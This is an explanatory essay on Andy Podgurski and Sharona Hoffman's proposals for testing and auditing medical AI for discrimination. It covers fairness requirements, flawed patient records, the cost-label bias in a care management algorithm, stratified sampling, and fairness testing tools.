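# Andy Podgurski's proposals for testing and auditing health care AI for bias

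## Why Podgurski treats bias in medical AI as a software engineering problem

Andy Podgurski, a professor of computer and data sciences at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio, studies how software fails and how to test it. According to Case School of Engineering's *Andy Podgurski, PhD*, Podgurski works on the reliability, safety and security of software, and on uses of statistics and causal inference (methods for telling causes from correlations) in software testing. The page lists health informatics, the study of computer systems that handle medical information, last. Podgurski's publications are also mostly about software. BibSLEIGH's *Andy Podgurski*, a bibliography page, lists 23 software papers between 1985 and 2017. Podgurski wrote fewer articles on health care, and wrote them with Sharona Hoffman, a lawyer and professor of law and bioethics at the same university.

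The best known of these for AI is Hoffman and Podgurski's *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care* (2020), published in the Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law, and Ethics. They argue that medical algorithms can discriminate against patients in ways that violate civil rights law, and that developers and hospitals have technical means of preventing this. Of the 49 pages, about 15 explain how medical AI works and how it can discriminate, about 15 cover law, and about ten, near the end, cover how to build, test and monitor an algorithm. They do not say who wrote which part. Podgurski is more likely to have written the engineering pages, but that is a guess, since Hoffman had by then published a book on electronic health records and medical big data.

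The algorithms in question are learning algorithms, which find patterns in past cases and use them to classify new ones. To train one to recognise cancer, developers give it many tumour scans, each labelled as malignant or benign, and it finds patterns that separate the two. When developers are satisfied with its performance, doctors can use it on scans of undiagnosed tumours. Some algorithms stay fixed after training, while others keep learning in use, so the same patient data may produce a different result a year later. Both kinds depend on their training data, and medical records can contain errors, leave out whole groups of patients, or preserve the effects of past discrimination.

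Hoffman and Podgurski concede that nobody has a generally accepted definition of fairness in AI. They borrow one with three parts from a 2018 paper by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues, *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*:

- **Equal outcomes:** minority and majority patients benefit equally from the AI in their health.
- **Equal performance:** the AI is equally accurate for both.
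- **Equal allocation:** the AI allocates resources proportionately to all groups.

"Minority" here covers everyone whom civil rights laws aim to protect, including women, older people and people with disabilities. The third part does not specify what the allocation should be proportionate to. If one group is sicker than another, allocating care by population size will give the sicker group a smaller share of care than its share of the need.

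### The argument

Hoffman and Podgurski argue that developing an AI algorithm is a form of software engineering. Well-managed software projects go through requirements analysis, design, implementation, testing, deployment and operation, and unfairness can enter at any of these phases. Developers should therefore specify fairness at the start and check for it throughout, as they would with safety or security. Hoffman and Podgurski quote the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who point out that algorithms are good at optimising what people ask for and unreliable about everything else, so a team that asks only for accuracy should not expect to get fairness too.

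The first premise is true in an obvious sense, but medical AI differs from a payroll program, whose rules a programmer writes. A learning algorithm derives its rules from data, and sometimes even its developers cannot tell how it reached a particular result. An unfair rule may therefore not appear in any line of code that a reviewer could point to. Hoffman and Podgurski address this by adding to the standard phases, and the premise still holds but depends a good deal on these additions. Implementation includes an extra stage in which developers train the algorithm on data from real patients, and testing also requires a large, representative sample of patients from outside the training data.

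The claim that unfairness can enter at any phase has less support. The authors write that fairness problems could "in principle" arise at any point, citing Rajkomar and colleagues, and that it "stands to reason" that design reviews would catch more of them if reviewers paid attention to fairness. This is plausible, but they offer examples rather than measurements. One algorithm chose patients for "high risk care management", a programme of extra help, and routinely failed to refer members of racial minorities. Its designers had built it to predict future costs, and they reduced the problem by replacing cost with a variable that combined predicted health and predicted cost. Another algorithm predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book their slots. Its inputs included ethnicity, religion, financial status and body mass index, and experts later redesigned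 it without them.

Better programming would not have helped in either case, because the faults lay in the designers' choice of what to predict and which data to use. This supports the idea that testing the finished code is not enough. But people noticed both problems only once the algorithms were running. The cases are evidence that unfairness can come in early, but not that an early review would have caught it.

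Hoffman and Podgurski write that they aim to show that experts can take a large number of steps to protect patients, not to offer a comprehensive blueprint for eliminating bias. They test no algorithms. For the phases of software development, they rely on general textbooks such as Ian Sommerville's *Software Engineering*, in a 2007 edition, and Karl Wiegers's *Software Requirements*, from 2003, both older than most of the medical AI they discuss. For what fairness adds to each phase, they rely heavily on Rajkomar and colleagues. Their contribution is to combine the two and present the result to lawyers who might write it into a statute.

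Validation covers any check that the software meets the needs it is supposed to meet, including a review of a written plan before any code exists. Testing is the form of validation that the authors consider final and most important, in which someone runs the software on chosen cases and compares its output with the requirements. An audit is a structured examination of an algorithm and its effects against stated criteria, and the maker, the hospital or an outsider can carry it out. Monitoring means taking repeated measurements while doctors are using the algorithm on patients. A hospital might still need to monitor software that passed its tests, for instance because the hospital's mix of patients changes.

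### Requirements, design and implementation

Requirements analysis means finding out and writing down what the software has to do. Hoffman and Podgurski want developers to consult each class of people with a stake in the result. For medical AI, these are representatives of protected groups and other patient groups, doctors and other caregivers, health informaticians, data scientists, and experts on discrimination. Together they should settle the algorithm's medical purpose, the circumstances of its use, its inputs and outputs, and its fairness requirements, along with the usual requirements for reliability, safety, performance, usability and security. They should then review the written requirements, and perhaps try out a prototype well before the production version.

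At this stage developers should also select specific measures for judging whether the algorithm meets each requirement. In a footnote, the authors give Wiegers's reason, that measurements are more accurate than subjective impressions. Arguably a better reason is that testing compares behaviour with requirements, so if the requirements contain no fairness criterion, no test result can count as a failure of fairness. A team that waits for the results before choosing its criterion can also pick one that the algorithm already meets.

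In the design phase, developers outline the solution's components, how they interact, how data flows between them, and what the user will see. For a learning algorithm, they also choose the type of model and its exact inputs and outputs. Both of the algorithms above went wrong in these last choices, so a fairness review is probably most useful here.

Implementing a learning algorithm takes relatively little new code because good implementations already exist in public code libraries. Developers mostly choose how to represent the data and which settings to use. They also build an interface to guide health care workers in applying the algorithm to the right medical problem. They then train the algorithm, and Hoffman and Podgurski consider it critically important that the patients in the training data represent the patients it will serve.

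### Can developers specify fairness like any other requirement?

Podgurski's whole scheme depends on stating fairness requirements that testers can check like any other requirement. A reliability requirement can set a numerical limit, such as at most one failure in ten thousand transactions, and a fairness requirement can do the same. For illustration, developers of a cancer detector might require that its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it correctly flags) be no more than three percentage points lower in any protected group than in the whole population.

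Knowing which groups to name in a requirement is difficult. Hoffman and Podgurski cite a study in which researchers interviewed and surveyed 267 machine learning practitioners, who reported struggling with this. Developers readily think of ethnicity and gender but may overlook whether someone is a native English speaker. One speech analysis tool misdiagnosed non-native speakers with Alzheimer's disease because it misinterpreted their pauses and mispronunciations. A requirement can only protect groups that somebody thought to include, although consulting widely makes omissions less likely.

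Another objection is that an algorithm cannot satisfy every kind of fairness, because some conflict. This seems less damaging than it first appears, because software requirements often conflict (security with ease of use, speed with cost) and engineers are used to setting priorities. But while a company can decide for itself how to trade speed against cost, a choice between two kinds of fairness determines which patients bear the errors, so it is less clear who should make it. The authors accept that the AI community may have to prioritise, but they give no rule for doing so when the patients' representatives and the doctors disagree.

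The hardest problem comes from the three-part definition itself. Developers can measure equal performance before release because it is a property of the algorithm, but equal outcomes depend on what a clinic does with the output. When clinics used the appointment algorithm's predictions to double-book, they diverted resources away from disadvantaged patients. Users who noticed the harm switched to sending reminders and reaching out to the people the algorithm identified, so its predictions helped those patients. Testing the software alone could not have distinguished the two uses. Developers can therefore specify equal accuracy much as they specify reliability, but requirements for outcomes, and largely for allocation too, have to cover the clinic as well as the code. Hoffman and Podgurski's advice to write down the circumstances of use partly addresses this problem.

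### Earlier proposals for health records

Twelve years before the article on discrimination, Hoffman and Podgurski made a similar case about electronic health record systems, the software hospitals use to keep patient files and order drugs. In *Finding a cure* (2008), they argued that the benefits of these systems would outweigh the risks only if developers rigorously followed the best practices of software engineering and medical informatics. They were worried about malfunctions, and described a hospital pharmacy whose program generated erroneous medication lists, so that patients in many wards received the wrong drugs.

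Their remedy was already similar to the later one. A regulator would approve new products, local committees would oversee each system, and monitoring would continue after approval. Systems would also keep audit trails (logs of who did what and when) and support capture and replay, in which a session is recorded so that an investigator can run it again later. Capture and replay is a software testing technique that Podgurski had worked on. BibSLEIGH lists a paper from 2000 in which Podgurski and three colleagues presented jRapture, a capture and replay tool. The 2020 article proposes a simpler method, in which experts review records of randomly sampled uses of an algorithm.

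The 2008 plan has not fared well as policy. When the federal government later issued rules on health information technology, Hoffman and Podgurski (2011) objected in *Meaningful Use and Certification of Health Information Technology* that the rules failed to address safety properly. *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices* (2022) explains that US statute now largely excludes health records from the category of medical devices.

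### What the software research contributes

Podgurski co-wrote the 2020 article, so any link between his own research and its proposals is an inference, though some links are easy to draw. In 1997 he co-wrote a paper on re-estimating a program's reliability after maintenance, and the 2020 article proposes that developers evaluate a changed algorithm as rigorously as they did before its first release. The article also calls for "a mechanism by which users can report discrimination", and a software paper he co-wrote a year later uses similar wording, "a mechanism by which users may report failures".

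That later paper belongs to Podgurski's research on using causal inference to locate faults, which other software engineers have taken up. *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering* (2022) found that 14 of the 16 papers in this area directly extended work by Baah, Podgurski and Harrold, and *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (2026) still cites that work. Automatic methods for finding faults usually score each statement in a program by how closely its behaviour correlates with failure. But a correct statement can get a high score because a faulty one controls whether it runs. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a common cause makes two things correlate although neither causes the other.

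Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, give an example from Google's Closure Compiler, where a programmer had written "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". Two of 6,050 tests failed. Two standard scoring methods gave the faulty condition the same score as 23 other variables and ranked it 17th. Their method, which adjusts for confounding, ranked it first among the conditions and fifth among all assignments. When they scored a correct condition without adjusting for the faulty one, the correct condition ranked above it.

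One could ask the same kind of question about a medical algorithm, such as whether race itself or something correlated with it explains a difference in patients' risk. The 2020 article makes surprisingly little use of such questions. It comes closest when it advises developers of algorithms that adjust for race to ask whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies the adjustment.

Podgurski's work on sampling is closer to the 2020 proposals. In 1999 Podgurski and colleagues published a method for estimating software reliability by stratified sampling, that is, by dividing a population into groups and drawing a random sample from each. The starting point was operational testing, in which, as Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, explain, testers choose cases according to the expected use of a program. The expensive part is that a person has to check whether each run was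 correct. The 1999 method reduces the number of checks. It records a profile of what the program did in each run, has a computer group runs with similar profiles, and asks people to check a random sample from every group. The estimated failure rate is then

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} \cdot \frac{f_h}{n_h}$$

where $N$ is the total number of runs, $N_h$ the number in group $h$, $n_h$ the number that people checked in that group, and $f_h$ the number of failures they found there.

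Suppose 9,000 runs fall into group A and 1,000 into group B, and testers check 50 of each. They find no failures in A and 10 in B. The estimated overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If A is free of failures, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a simple random sample of 100 runs. Dividing the runs would not reduce the error if failures were spread evenly over both groups.

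Some evidence suggests that sampling of this kind works. *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, a 2001 paper by Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski, reported that sampling from such groups found failures more effectively than simple random sampling. The best strategy was adaptive sampling, which uses early finds to direct the later search. For neural networks, Guerriero and colleagues tested five new sampling techniques, some of which divide the data into groups. The new techniques did better than three existing ones in almost all the settings tested.

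Hoffman and Podgurski also recommend stratified and adaptive sampling for protected groups so rare that a simple random sample would probably include too few of their members. In their footnotes, they cite a statistics textbook and a book on sampling rare species for this, but none of Podgurski's own papers. Their purpose differs from that of a reliability engineer, who divides runs into groups to better estimate one overall failure rate, which is 2% in the example. If the groups were patients, group B's failure rate of one in five would be the figure that mattered.

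## Checking the data before training and testing

Developers of medical AI mostly know patients through their records, unlike software testers, who can look at what a program did in each run they sample. Hoffman and Podgurski distinguish three problems with patient records, each of which needs its own check: measurement error, selection bias and feedback loop bias.

Measurement error is the difference between a quantity's true value and its recorded value. Patients without insurance or a regular doctor often visit several clinics, each of which holds only part of their history. An algorithm that receives only one part may miss a disease that the full history would reveal. To find such errors, developers can draw a random sample of records, check them against another source, such as patient interviews or other clinics' files, and calculate the error rate for each group.

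Selection bias arises when the patients in the data do not represent the patients of interest. Hoffman and Podgurski's examples include programs that distinguish malignant moles from benign ones. The images came heavily from fair-skinned people in the United States, Europe and Australia, and two commentators worried that the programs would misdiagnose people of colour. That worry seems justified, since *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* reports that dermatology models often perform worse on dark skin. Checking for selection bias means comparing the make-up of the data with that of the patients whom the algorithm will serve. This only works for recorded traits, so a collection of images cannot be checked for skin tone if that information is missing.

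Feedback loop bias occurs when an algorithm learns from records of past unequal treatment and repeats it. According to one study that Hoffman and Podgurski cite, women are less likely than men to receive lipid-lowering drugs and certain hospital procedures, although they are more likely to suffer hypertension and heart failure. The training data typically do not indicate that the women's care was inadequate, so an algorithm will probably learn to recommend less care for women. Comparing the records with the pharmacy's would not reveal this bias, because the women did get fewer drugs. Developers would have to compare treatment with need, for instance by checking whether women and men with the same test results were equally likely to receive the drug.

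### How accurate are the records?

Hoffman and Podgurski had discussed flawed records at more length in *The Use and Misuse of Biomedical Data* (2013), an article on research with large medical databases. It gives error rates of 2.3% to 26.9% in cancer research databases, and a count of 939 unintentional medication discrepancies among 180 patients, or about five each. These figures are dated, and because they are overall rates, they cannot show whether the errors mostly affected some groups, which is what matters for discrimination.

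Some measurement errors differ by group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Their accuracy varies across racial groups, but their readings go into the record like any other measurement.

Health records often list a patient's race incorrectly. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites Klinger and colleagues' comparison of electronic records with patients' own reports. The records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients, but 98.8% of those who were not Black and 99.8% of those who were not Hispanic. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* describes a smaller survey at two New York clinics, where 33% of respondents at one and 22% at the other identified themselves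 differently from their records. Clerks have often decided a patient's race from a surname or appearance. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* explains that staff in England sometimes assume a patient's ethnicity, and that the assumption carries over into later records.

These errors undermine the other checks, all of which compare groups. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are Black, and an algorithm makes errors for 20% of them and 10% of everyone else. At the rates that Klinger and colleagues found, the records would correctly list 709 Black patients as Black, wrongly list 108 other patients as Black, and count the remaining 291 Black patients with everyone else. A tester relying on the records would measure error rates of 18.7% and 10.3%, a gap of about eight percentage points instead of the true ten. This assumes that the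 misrecorded patients are otherwise typical of their groups. The distortion could be larger if they also have the most fragmented histories.

Analysts commonly handle missing entries by dropping the patients or filling the gaps with estimates, but both can introduce bias, according to *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*. Asking patients is probably better. For *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) surveyed young patients and their caregivers in person in inpatient, emergency, urgent and primary care, and compared the answers with the records. A hospital could do the same for a sample of its patients before supplying data to a developer.

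### Causal diagrams

Correct records can still mislead, and the 2013 article uses causal diagrams to explain how, with a blood pressure drug as an example. A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with severe hypertension, one arrow runs from severity to the drug and another from severity to stroke. Severity is then a confounder, a common cause of both drug use and stroke. Podgurski's fault localisation work adjusts for the same kind of common cause.

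In a hypothetical example, 800 of 1,000 patients with severe hypertension take the drug, as do 200 of 1,000 with mild hypertension. The drug cuts the risk of stroke by a quarter, from 20% to 15% in severe cases and from 4% to 3% in mild ones. Of the 1,000 patients who take the drug, 126 will have a stroke, compared with 72 of the 1,000 who don't. An algorithm that learned from these totals would treat a useful drug as dangerous. Comparing patients with equally severe hypertension removes the error.

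The same diagram can show selection bias. If patients move to another clinic after the drug makes them ill, an arrow runs from the harm to a patient's presence in the database, and the drug will look safer than it is. For feedback loop bias, arrows run from both the patient's need and the patient's sex to the recorded treatment. To draw the diagram, developers have to say what produced each column of their data, which seems to be its main use here.

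However, the data cannot confirm that the diagram is right. Many different causal models could have produced the same data set, as Kusner and Loftus point out in an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge. The remedies in the 2013 article were educational as well as technical and methodological, which makes sense if the people who analyse the data have to supply this knowledge themselves.

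### Random and stratified sampling

The 2020 article's main remedy for selection bias is random sampling, which picks patients at random and gives everyone in the population some chance of selection. But a simple random sample may include too few members of a small group to estimate the error rate for that group reliably. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of its members, usually between 11 and 29. With an error rate of 20%, a tester would expect only about four errors among 20 people.

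A stratified sample of the same size could take 300 patients from the group and 700 from the rest. If the algorithm is wrong for 20% of the group and 10% of the others, the tester will find 60 errors and 70 errors. Adding them up gives 130 errors in 1,000, or 13%, which is too high because the group makes up 30% of the sample and only 2% of the population. Weighting each rate by its share of the population, as in Podgurski's 1999 reliability method, gives the correct figure:

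$$0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.98 \times 0.10 = 0.102$$

or 10.2%.

When developers train an algorithm on a sample in which a small group is fifteen times as common as in reality, they also have to decide whether to weight the cases. Weighting restores the group's real share of 2%, so a rule that is wrong for every member lowers overall accuracy by only two percentage points. Hoffman and Podgurski illustrate this danger with a textbook example, the rule that most birds fly, which is simple and useful but fails for ostriches. An algorithm may learn such a rule if it does well enough on the training data, so even a perfectly representative sample may serve a small group poorly. Without weights, the group has more influence, but its inflated share can make the predicted risks inaccurate.

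Sampling also cannot select people who are not in the records, however the database is divided. Hoffman and Podgurski quote scholars who note that racial minorities, immigrants and poor people are often missing from health records, partly because they lack insurance or access to care. An algorithm may then treat a lack of information about a group as a lack of disease.

### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

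Hoffman and Podgurski concede that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination even when developers have accurate records of a representative sample. Their example is the appointment tool, which used the number of appointments a patient had missed before as one of its inputs. That number may have been recorded accurately, but it was higher for poor patients, who more often lack transport, childcare or time off work.

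The algorithm for high-risk care management provides much stronger evidence, because researchers could examine how it worked. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, obtained its inputs, its scores and the outcome its makers had trained it to predict, along with patients' later health. They studied every primary care patient with a certain type of insurance contract at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

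The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the scores did not measure medical need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at a given score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients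 below it, until the next patients to be swapped were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the label, since the makers had used cost as a stand-in for need. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients later cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. But Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and distrust of the health care system. An algorithm that predicts these costs correctly will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

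To see how much depended on the label, they trained three new algorithms in the same way on two thirds of the data, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on the remaining third. This is what each algorithm's top 3% of patients looked like:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
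| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The algorithms differed by only a few points in how much cost or illness they captured, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from one algorithm to another. A team looking only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one label to another.

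Doctors did not make up for the fault. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each band of scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer switched to the combined label of health and cost, and kept the sample, inputs and training process the same, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is a large reduction for a change to one variable, but it was calculated from existing data and does not show that any patient's health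 improved.

### Would a data check have found it?

Checking the records for accuracy would not have found the fault, because the dollar amounts were right. A more representative sample would not have found it either. The researchers found the bias among all the eligible patients of a hospital, and adding more Black patients would mainly have made the algorithm predict more precisely how little insurers spend on them. Even comparing accuracy by race would have missed the fault if the tester had compared predicted costs with actual costs.

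Using cost as a stand-in for need seems to be a form of measurement error. If the quantity of interest is need and the recorded value is cost, the difference between them fits Hoffman and Podgurski's definition, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* classes poor stand-ins as a kind of measurement bias. But the data check helps only if the developer has already written down that the algorithm should predict need.

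Later researchers have turned the lesson into specific checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also warns about inputs, citing a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, apparently because they mark people who use a lot of health care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the care management case to examine how the choice of such inputs affects which patients an algorithm selects.

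*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels by race before anyone builds the full algorithm. In the same kind of cost problem, its developers report that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of three labels. Someone still has to propose a better label for AEquity to compare.

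Better labels have the same weakness to some degree. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them, so the repaired algorithm may still underestimate the needs of patients with the least access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues' use of blood tests and blood pressure readings partly addresses this problem, but patients have to visit a clinic for those too.

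Developers often work with data that others collected for another purpose, such as billing, so they may not know about these weaknesses. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* argues that those who produce health data cannot always remove the causes of bias, but can document what the data are for, what they contain and how they recommend using them. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* sets out STANDING Together, the most ambitious attempt at a standard. Over three online rounds and one meeting, 194 participants from 25 countries voted and commented on 32 proposals, which led to 29 recommendations. Some cover how curators should document the contents and limitations of their data sets, and others cover how developers should use the data.

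If a note had said that the data set recorded spending and that some groups had less access to care, someone might well have questioned the cost label. But the recommendations represent expert agreement, which is not evidence that documentation reduces bias. They are also not yet routine. *Data Fit for Health Equity* reports that British and Australian medical regulators have acknowledged them, but that developers still lack documentation standards and operating guidance for applying them.

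## Testing performance separately for each patient group

Developers can learn about weaknesses in their data from documentation, but they have to run an algorithm to find out how it performs on patients. Hoffman and Podgurski recommend that developers do this before general release, on a large, representative sample of new patients. The patients need to be new because an algorithm can partly memorise the cases it learned from, so its results on those cases would look too good.

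Developers should collect three kinds of measures, which roughly match the three parts of the article's definition of fairness. The first is the outcome of interest, such as the proportion of patients who get a correct diagnosis because the algorithm was used. The second is predictive performance, including sensitivity and specificity. The third is whether the algorithm allocates care fairly and proportionately. Where possible, developers should calculate each measure for the whole sample, for protected groups, and for everyone else.

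Outcomes are the hardest to measure. Developers can calculate sensitivity from old scans with known diagnoses, but they have to compare doctors who use an algorithm with doctors who don't to learn whether it improves diagnosis. Tests of how AI devices affect patient outcomes seem to be very rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by early December 2025.

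### What an average can hide

Suppose developers test a cancer detector on 1,000 patients who have cancer, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. It finds 810 of the cancers in group A (90%) and 70 of those in group B (70%). Its overall sensitivity is 88%, even though the detector is three times as likely to miss a cancer in group B as in group A.

The figure for group B is also less certain. If $n$ is the number of sick patients tested and $p$ is the measured sensitivity, the approximate 95% margin of error is

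$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or 2 percentage points for group A and 9 for group B. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 29. A smaller gap would have settled little. If the detector had found 84 of the cancers in group B, the developers could not have told whether it was really worse for that group.

Only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity, so the total sample must be much larger than these numbers. If 5% of patients have cancer, developers have to test about 20,000 people to include 1,000 with cancer. Cutting group B's margin of error to 3 percentage points would take about 900 patients with cancer from that group, which means testing about 18,000 of its members. Stratified sampling lets developers select more people from group B, but they still have to find them. Hoffman and Podgurski acknowledge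 that a large enough sample may be very difficult to obtain. They refer to techniques for reducing bias in data, but these can't replace missing patients.

Patients also belong to several groups at once, so testing by sex and by age separately can miss disparities. Suppose an algorithm finds 90% of cases in younger women and older men, but only 50% in older women and younger men. If these four groups have the same number of cases, sensitivity is 70% for women, men, younger people and older people alike.

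Testing every combination causes problems too. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations, many with very few patients. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about four would seem to differ from the average by chance, even if the algorithm worked equally well for everyone. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, which makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect. Hoffman and Podgurski do not say which combinations to test. The best option for developers is probably to name the most important ones in the requirements, before anyone has seen the results.

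### When kinds of fairness conflict

Even if sensitivity and specificity are the same across groups, a positive result may be right more often in one group than in another. Suppose both are 90% for everyone, but 20% of a high-risk group and 5% of a low-risk group are sick. Of 1,000 high-risk patients, the algorithm flags 180 of the 200 who are sick and 80 of the 800 who are healthy, so a positive result is right 69% of the time. Of 1,000 low-risk patients, it flags 45 of the 50 who are sick and 95 of the 950 who are healthy, so a positive result is right 32% of the time.

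Developers could make positive results equally reliable by raising specificity to about 98% for the low-risk group. But then healthy people in the high-risk group would be nearly five times as likely to get a false alarm. When disease rates differ between groups, no useful algorithm can equalise sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive results across them unless it makes no false alarms.

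The same conflict seems to lie behind a dispute that Hoffman and Podgurski mention, over a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica reported that the program wrongly predicted reoffending almost twice as often for Black defendants as for White defendants. The program's owner replied that its predictions that a defendant would reoffend were about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true if recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups.

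The article's main example is a lender who requires an income of \$75,000. If White applicants earn more on average, the lender can treat people with identical finances alike, or approve the same percentage of each race, but cannot do both. Hoffman and Podgurski conclude that full equality of outcomes, performance and allocation is probably impossible, and that developers will sometimes have to set priorities. In medicine, these priorities could depend on how much harm each type of error causes. If a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan, equal sensitivity across groups seems more important than equally reliable positive results.

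### What a gap between groups means

A gap in performance does not always mean that the algorithm is at fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model, trained on representative data, will generally perform unequally if the groups differ in their health.

For example, suppose that in both groups, 80% of patients with a high blood test result are sick, as are 40% of those with a borderline result. An algorithm estimates these risks correctly and flags anyone whose risk is above 50%. Group A has 100 patients with high results and 100 with borderline results. Of these, 120 are sick, and the algorithm flags 80 of them, a sensitivity of 67%. Group B has 100 patients with high results and 300 with borderline results. Of these, 200 are sick, and the algorithm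 flags 80 of them, a sensitivity of 40%. The algorithm treats patients with the same result identically, so the gap comes entirely from the larger number of borderline patients in group B.

Equal performance across groups can be just as misleading. The care management algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients but underestimated Black patients' needs.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison, in which testers reweight the whole population to have the same mix of some characteristic as the group of interest and then compare performance. In the example, giving the whole population group B's mix of test results lowers sensitivity for the whole population to 40%, and the gap disappears. In an experiment with US census data, these adjustments explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than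 when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance. The 2020 article does not suggest such adjustments for comparing patient groups.

The controlled comparison also has weaknesses. Testers need to know enough about the causes of the data to choose what to adjust for. A bad algorithm can also pass if it does equally badly for everyone with the same test result. If the sample is unrepresentative, neither kind of comparison may be valid unless testers know how it was selected.

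The criticism also depends on the assumption, which Pfohl and colleagues state, that predicting as accurately as possible for each group serves fairness. In the example, the clinic would still miss 60% of the sick people in group B. Retraining the algorithm on the same blood test would not help them, but a lower threshold or a second test for borderline patients might. The simple comparison that Hoffman and Podgurski recommend is therefore still useful for finding problems, whose causes developers then have to investigate.

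### Changing only the protected attribute

Software engineers have another test for discrimination that doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool that generates random inputs for a program, changes only a protected attribute such as race, and checks whether the output changes. Its causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which the output changes. Themis keeps sampling until the margin of error, calculated with the same formula as for the cancer detector, is small enough.

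This method directly tests whether a lender treats otherwise identical applicants alike. Hoffman and Podgurski took their loan example from Brun and Meliou but did not include the method in their advice on testing.

Galhotra and colleagues used Themis to test 20 versions of eight financial programs, 12 of which used methods meant to prevent discrimination. One program, trained to avoid gender discrimination, gave men and women favourable results at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. But changing only the gender altered the result for 11.27% of inputs. Comparing the rates for men and women did not reveal this because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

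In another experiment with the same program, changing gender, marital status or race, alone or together, altered the result for 77.2% of inputs. This is weak evidence that the program was especially unfair to people with particular combinations of these attributes, because the percentage can never fall as testers add attributes, and changing only race or only marital status altered the result for about 36% of inputs in each case.

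In medicine, a changed output may also be correct, since sex and age affect the risk of many diseases. A more serious problem is that changing one attribute leaves everything related to it unchanged, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers. The care management algorithm did not use race as an input, so its racial discrimination score would have been zero. A stricter test would also change the inputs that depend on race, but testers would need to know which ones those are.

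Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, try to include these related attributes. Their method, CausalFT, uses the training data to estimate which other attribute has the strongest causal link with the protected one, and lets both vary together. It improved existing test generators in 1,209 of 1,296 cases (93%), but some of the gain may come from its broader definition of discrimination, which also counts results where both attributes differ.

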